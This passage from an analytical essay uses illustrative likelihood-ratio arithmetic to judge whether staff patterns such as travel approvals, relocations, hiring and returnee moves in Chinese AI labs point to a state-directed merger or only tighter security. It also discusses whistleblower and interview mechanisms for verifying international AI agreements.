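| Patents | Nothing for about 18 months, and possibly nothing later |
| Company filings | Nothing |
| Journalists' sources | Possibly a tip from a colleague who noticed the empty desks |

Public documents would be more useful for detecting a merger that changed people's employers. The September list shows that DeepSeek still claims its core authors as its own, but it doesn't show what each of them works on.

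### Interviews and whistleblowers

Researchers who study international agreements on AI have looked at how one country could find another's secret project through its staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers an agreement that bans certain kinds of research. It suggests anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, interviews with high-risk researchers about their work since the ban, and financial intelligence to detect hiring. It also suggests that investigators could pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts, and that monitoring published research might work against people who break the rules openly.

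*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that an employee in an interview may reveal a violation by accident, whereas a whistleblower does so on purpose. An engineer who claims to have spent a year improving a shopping assistant should be able to describe the work in some detail. But companies have legitimate secrets, so governments would probably limit the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance. Lie detectors are not reliable enough to make up for these limits.

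*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. The rating covers how easily governments could set them up, not how likely they are to expose anything. Inspectors would need to meet researchers in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and whistleblowers would need channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and perhaps asylum.

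A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that people inside a secret project may speak out because they fear what they are building, and that this risk could deter a government from starting one. Governments could also pay whistleblowers, though other countries might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

China has not signed any agreement that gives foreign inspectors the right to interview Alibaba's engineers. That leaves national intelligence agencies, which have decades of experience at this work but rarely publish their findings, and whistleblowers, who act without protection. A researcher who needs permission for every trip abroad would also find it hard to reach a neutral place.

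### How likely is a trace?

A simple calculation shows why the number of people involved matters so much. All the figures in it are illustrative.

Suppose the state has moved 150 researchers to a secret project, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of leaving a public trace, such as a careless post or a patent with an unexpected co-inventor. The chance that none of them leaves a trace in a year is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, so the chance of at least one trace is about 95 percent. If secrecy cuts each person's yearly chance to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one trace falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53 percent.

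A young project could easily go unnoticed even with poor security. At the original rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of a trace in the first three months is also only about 53 percent.

The calculation assumes that each researcher's chance of leaving a trace is independent of the others'. But they would share a security office, rules about phones and perhaps a dormitory, so good security would make traces less likely from all of them at once. Suppose an observer thinks the two rates are equally likely. If the researchers were independent, the average rate of 1.25 percent would give an 85 percent chance of a trace. But security is either loose or tight for the whole group, so the correct figure is the average of 95 and 53 percent, or about 74 percent. Traces can also come in clusters, because a single defector may name everyone else.

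About eight names have disappeared without explanation from DeepSeek's 2026 author lists, and most or all of these disappearances probably have ordinary causes. An analyst who found one more would have no reason to think it special, so it would not be a useful trace.

Travel limits make the lower rate more plausible, because researchers who no longer go abroad have fewer foreign co-authors and talk less often with former classmates overseas and with recruiters who ask about their work. If a project existed, the probability of a whole year passing without a trace would be about 5 percent at the higher rate and 47 percent at the lower one. A year without a trace is therefore fairly strong evidence against a project at the higher rate, but weak evidence at the lower one.

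The travel restrictions affect traces inside China less. Companies there still publish author lists, and Chinese reporters still follow moves between ByteDance and Tencent, so the lack of any sign of a merger in these sources loses less of its value as evidence. The restrictions mainly threaten contact with people abroad, which can matter more than any document, as it did in Pasechnik's case.

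## Which staff patterns separate mobilization from tighter security

You can use the likelihood ratio to work out how far a staff pattern should change your mind. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When new evidence arrives, you multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

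The prior and posterior odds are the odds you assign to mobilization before and after the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation with mobilization divided by its probability without it.

When both explanations predict an observation about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. An engineer's husband might need permission to spend a week in Bangkok whether China is merging its laboratories or only guarding them. That requirement would shock people in most countries, but it may do little to show which explanation is right.

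### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often governments do these things. The example starts with an assumed 5 percent chance that the Chinese state had begun merging the leading private laboratories by December 2026 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a 95 percent chance that it had only tightened security.

You then learn that leading researchers need prior approval to travel abroad. A state assembling a national project would require this with a probability of perhaps 90 percent. A state only guarding its companies might require it too, as China has long done with nuclear scientists, with a probability of perhaps 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so your odds rise from 0.053 to 0.079, or a probability of about 7 percent.

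Suppose next that senior staff from three rival laboratories move to one site. This might be 50 percent likely under mobilization, since a project could instead leave people in their old offices for a while. It might be 1 percent likely under tighter security, because competitors occasionally set up a joint laboratory. On these estimates, the move is 50 times as likely under mobilization, which raises your probability of mobilization from 7 percent to about 80 percent.

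The rivals might instead keep hiring freely from each other. If that is 20 percent likely under mobilization and 90 percent likely under tightening, the likelihood ratio is 0.22, and your 7 percent estimate for mobilization falls to about 2 percent.

Chinese AI companies have been hiring freely from one another. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a count by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet of more than 100 senior engineers and executives who left leading internet companies within a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed division, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Those 30 moves look more like ordinary hiring than a group relocation, because they were spread over a year in a market where rivals bid for staff, and Seed has about 2,000 employees, according to 이, in *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*.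 Few core researchers have left DeepSeek, but recruiters told Tech Planet that an offer to a senior researcher there has to reach 20 million yuan a year (about $2.8 million) to be competitive.

You could challenge each guess in the example. The 20 percent for free hiring applies to a project that is well advanced. A merger in its first month would hardly have disturbed the labour market, so free hiring might be 85 percent likely, and your estimate would stay at about 7 percent.

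The 80 percent result is fragile too, because it depends on the assumed 1 percent chance of a relocation without a merger. You would normally learn of a relocation from a newspaper, and newspapers make mistakes. If the chance of reading such a report without a merger is 5 percent, the ratio drops from 50 to 10 and the result drops from 80 percent to 44 percent.

### Three reports about one policy

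The Wall Street Journal reported the advice against trips to the United States, and Bloomberg later reported the approval requirement and its extension to relatives. Counting these as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate the case for a national project. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, counting them separately would raise the probability of such a project from 5 percent to 15 percent.

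Multiplying the ratios in this way would be wrong because it assumes that the reports are independent. Once officials have decided that certain engineers must ask before travelling, they have an obvious reason to think about the engineers' families, whether or not they plan a merger. The two Bloomberg articles may also share some sources. The correct ratio for the second report is how much likelier it is under mobilization, given the first. If this ratio is 1.1 for each later report, all three together raise the probability of mobilization from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

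The same caution applies to evidence against a merger. A hundred job moves between companies are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because they all depend on companies still being allowed to hire each other's staff.

### Where to start

The result also depends on the prior, and reasonable people differ about that. The table repeats the example for three starting points.

| Prior | After travel approval | Then staff of three rivals move to one site | Or free hiring continues instead |
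|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 43% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 7% | 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 27% | 95% | 8% |

The travel reports leave a sceptic a sceptic. A real relocation would bring even the sceptic close to even odds.

One reason for a higher prior is fear of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. Officials seem to share this fear. Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply concerned that Washington might use Mythos against China (The Standard, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

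The officials' response points the other way, because they were dealing with separate companies with their own models. The Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to their best models, and one source said the officials discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

Officials can also control laboratories without merging them. On ChinaTalk, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the first rules on generative AI. Since then, the rules have burdened companies with tests, mostly of political and social content. A government with a working licensing system has less need to merge laboratories. A prior between 1 and 20 percent for a national project seems defensible, though the upper end requires a fairly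 strong belief that Chinese leaders want AGI soon.

### Ten patterns

The next table makes the same comparison for ten staff patterns. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below about 2, "moderate" between 2 and 10, and "strong" above 10. The ratings are judgements, like the numbers in the example.

| Pattern | If the state is mobilizing | If it is only tightening security | Strength | Seen by December 2026? |
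|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval for travel | Very likely | Likely, as for nuclear scientists | Weak | Yes, according to Bloomberg |
| Approval for relatives' travel | Likely | Fairly likely | Weak | Yes, for some executives, according to Bloomberg |
| Passport safekeeping | Likely | Likely, as in schools and state companies | Weak | At DeepSeek, according to The Information |
| **Group relocation** | Teams from several laboratories move to one site | Teams stay with their employers | Strong | No public report |
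| **Compulsory secondment** | Core engineers from several rivals work for one state-directed team | A few experts help with tests or inspections | Strong if several rivals lose core staff | No public report |
| Hiring freezes | Leading laboratories stop hiring researchers together | One company cuts costs while others hire | Moderate | No, rivals still poach |
| Core authors falling silent | Names vanish from several companies' reports at once | Companies publish less but keep the people | Moderate | No sign of it at DeepSeek |
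| **Returnees sent to one institution** | Most senior returnees join one employer | Returnees follow the best offer | Strong | No, they spread out |
| **A common chief scientist** | One person directs training at several laboratories | Each company has its own | Strong | No |
| Competing releases continuing | Fewer separate flagship models as the merger advances | Releases continue | Moderate, *against* mobilization | Yes |

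The strong signs of mobilization, as opposed to tighter security, all involve people from different companies reporting to the same boss, or at least working in the same place. A government can guard engineers closely without bringing them together with staff from other companies.

**Secondments** are an ambiguous sign of mobilization, because a cautious state might borrow engineers for other reasons. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios for a Chinese Mythos, ministries get access first, then trusted companies, and later the public. Engineers from the developer might then spend months on secondment in government offices, helping officials find and repair security holes in important software. They would not be training a new model, and engineers from rival laboratories would have no reason to join them.

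A single company may also freeze hiring because it has given up on training its own large models. A recruiter told Tech Planet that fewer teams still do pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on it. A hiring freeze would be more suspicious if ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot all began one in the same month while still well funded.

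Companies are currently paying to keep staff. In May 2026 ByteDance gave employees in its Seed division a new kind of share, tied to the value of the company's AI business, after Tencent had hired several of the division's important people. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chip designer Cambricon granted shares to 85 percent of its workforce and the equipment maker AMEC to more than 97 percent. Like DeepSeek's funding round, these grants suggest that companies still have to compete for staff, though China's secret chipmaking effort reportedly paid large bonuses too.

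A company might also stop publishing author lists to hinder headhunters, so their absence counts only as moderate evidence. So far the lists still show researchers moving between rivals. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the technology publication 36Kr on 华尔街见闻, describes a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 who joined Moonshot this year and is listed as an author on its Kimi K3 report. According to an industry source, he mainly worked on training the model to write code as an agent, which had been Zhipu's strength.

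More researchers are returning to China, but they are joining different companies. Three headhunters told the Financial Times that they had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the year before April 2026, up from fewer than ten in the previous year, according to 이 in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, joined Alibaba, and a former OpenAI researcher had already founded a robotics company in Shenzhen. The two best-known returnees, Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu, still work for rival companies.

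**Competing releases** are weaker evidence against a merger than they look, because laboratories that had begun to merge might still finish and sell the models they had already started. The Chinese companies in *AI 2027* complete their existing work in this way. Open releases are slightly stronger evidence, because a partner in a secret project would have a reason not to give away its newest model, though it might give away last year's. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* notes that Alibaba had kept Qwen-3.7 closed but announced in July that it would release Qwen-3.8 openly.

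A pause in model releases would also be ambiguous. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). If several laboratories stopped releasing models in the spring of 2027, a chip shortage would be the first explanation to check.

### A register of key people

The best argument that the travel limits are early mobilization rests on Bloomberg's May report, printed by The Straits Times, that officials select people partly by their importance to the country. To do this, someone must have compared engineers across companies, which would produce a state register of the people who matter most to Chinese AI.

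A merged project would need a register of AI researchers, because its director would have to know who can lead pre-training, who can rescue a failing training run, and which company employs them. Drawing up the register takes time and attracts little attention, so a government that planned a merger would probably do it well before moving anyone. On this view, the absence of relocations in 2026 doesn't count against a planned merger, because 2026 is too early for them.

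The premise is sound, but a state that only wanted to guard its companies would need a register too:

- **Border control.** Immigration officers cannot enforce a travel restriction without a name.
- **Export control.** If the proposed controls on AI technology take effect, the Commerce Ministry will want to know who could explain the controlled methods to a foreigner.
- **Protection abroad.** Officials who fear that a foreign government will detain an important scientist have to know who the important scientists are.

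A register is also easy to make. A headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. ByteDance drew up its own list of a few hundred core researchers in 2024, when it began recruiting them in earnest. Since a company's personnel department can make such a list just to fill vacancies, a similar list in a ministry is weak evidence of what the ministry wants it for.

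Counting the register as well as the approval requirement is mostly double counting, because officials cannot run an approval system without a list of the people who need approval. The register adds only the detail that officials select people by importance. If this is 95 percent likely under mobilization and 70 percent likely under tightening, since people who want to stop leaks also care about who knows what, your estimate would rise from 7 percent to about 10.

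The people reportedly on the list fit an effort to protect companies and their secrets slightly better than a national AI project. They include founders and executives as well as researchers, and the September report on families concerned the heads of AI and chip companies. A protective list would include a founder who might sell the company to Meta, but a training project could manage without most founders. The project would want a gifted engineer, even one who recently changed jobs and knows few secrets.

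Three findings would make the argument for mobilization much stronger. Officials might ask companies which engineers they could spare and who could replace them, which has nothing to do with stopping leaks. The register might belong to a body with the power to assign staff, such as the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Or people on the register might need permission to change jobs inside China. Outsiders would have a fair chance of learning about a job-change rule, because recruiters would soon hear of it from candidates who had to turn them down. The reason for the rule would still need checking, because the state could also impose it by classifying the researchers' work as secret.

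Anyone who believes in early mobilization should say when it would become visible, because otherwise no observation can count against the theory. In the *AI 2027* scenario, about a year passes between the first sharing of information and the creation of a merged team. If a real project started around the time of Bloomberg's May report and kept a similar pace, relocations or secondments should start to appear by the summer of 2027.

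### The American rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 a new American rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips. The rule could raise the prior probability of a national AI project, because laboratories short of chips have more to gain from pooling them.

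Pak explains in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that Chinese companies had rented the chips from data centres in places such as South-East Asia, which could buy them legally. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is very little given that Chinese recruiters prize experience of training on 10,000 chips.

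The limit covers the obvious workarounds, at least on paper. It applies to the total across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers foreign affiliates of Chinese companies and customers who train models on their behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese clients above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

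Laboratories that are short of chips have a reason to pool them. If five laboratories each have half the chips they need for their next model, they can train five disappointing models or combine their chips and train one or two good ones. This incentive should be strongest in the next year or so. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers had not kept up with demand but that this could change from 2027.

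Pooling has practical problems, however. Alibaba trains on its own chips and DeepSeek reportedly on Huawei's, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. According to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026), a government research institute says differences between Chinese chips make it costly to move a model from one kind to another. Training a single model across several companies' chips would be even harder. Alibaba would also have to share chips it designed for itself with rivals that have none of their own.

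The state could also ration chips without moving any researchers, for example by giving DeepSeek first claim on Huawei's chips. Companies are also finding commercial ways to supply computing power. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) describes a plan by JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads to build a large cluster of Chinese chips and offer its capacity to other companies.

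The rule probably justifies only a somewhat higher prior for 2027. If you raised it from 5 to 8 percent, the travel approvals would raise your estimate to about 12 percent, and continued free hiring would then lower it to about 3 percent. The rule cannot explain the travel limits, because Bloomberg reported them months earlier.

### Shared programmes without merged staff

The state could also choose something between tighter security and a merger, though the calculation so far has counted everything short of a merger as tighter security. It could pick a few hard problems, such as training very large models on Chinese chips, give each laboratory one part, and require them all to share the results. Researchers would keep their jobs, and every company would still train its own model. No such programme among the leading private laboratories is publicly known.

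Looser kinds of cooperation already exist. When the AI company SenseTime released a small model on 17 November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day. The preparation presumably took weeks of contact between engineers at competing companies. Someone watching their movements might have suspected a merger, but the chipmakers remained separate and no state director was in charge of the model.

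Leaving out the middle option, a shared programme, can badly distort the result. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the prior is 5 percent for mobilization, 15 percent for a shared programme and 80 percent for tighter security alone. Evidence then emerges that the chief scientists of three rival laboratories meet every month at a ministry. The assumed probability of this evidence is 70 percent under mobilization, 60 percent under a shared programme and 5 percent under tighter security alone.

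| Explanation | Prior | Chance of monthly meetings | After the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilization | 5% | 70% | 21% |
| Shared programme | 15% | 60% | 55% |
| Tighter security alone | 80% | 5% | 24% |

The meetings make a shared programme the most likely explanation. An analyst who ignored that possibility would compare 70 percent with 5 percent, get a ratio of 14, and put the probability of mobilization at 42 percent, twice the correct figure.

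Staff patterns can help tell a shared programme from a merger. In a shared programme, engineers might write papers together or visit another company for a few weeks, but they would return to their own teams, and their employers would keep separate release dates. In a merger, they would stay, and eventually someone would cancel one of the models. A shared programme could still turn into a merger later, because people who have worked together for a year are easier to combine and officials would have learned which of them to choose.

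### False alarms and missed projects

How sure you need to be before acting depends on what each mistake would cost. If you respond to a project that does not exist, you pay for a false alarm. If you fail to respond to one that does, you pay for a missed project. It makes sense to act when the probability of a project is higher than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed project)

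If missing a project is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the probability of a project is above 9 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Failing to detect a national project could do great harm. Governments might negotiate with companies that no longer made the decisions, or sign an agreement to slow AI development while the project sped ahead in secret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has raised a similar concern, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from this passage. The harm would depend partly on how far China lags behind. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months after the latest restrictions, compared with three to six months in September. A longer lag gives other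 countries more time to discover a project, unless merging the laboratories closes the gap very quickly.

False alarms also do harm, which people who worry about China tend to forget. Qian argues that American anxiety about losing a race leads people to overreact to selective evidence, and that they mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole landscape. A report about an engineer's husband who needs permission to travel could be misused in this way. If American officials took it as proof of a Chinese Manhattan Project, American companies might drop their plans to slow down, and the government might start a crash project. Beijing would then have a much better reason to merge its laboratories. Chinese researchers in the United States would also come under suspicion, and more such scientists left after past investigations.

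How probable a national project must be to justify a response depends on the response. Comparing the author lists of DeepSeek and Moonshot takes an analyst perhaps a week, so it is worth doing even if the probability is only 2 percent. An American crash project could do as much damage as the project it was meant to counter, so a 7 percent probability would be far too low to justify one. Even if a newspaper reported that three laboratories had moved their senior staff to one site, the sensible next step would be to check whether the report was true.
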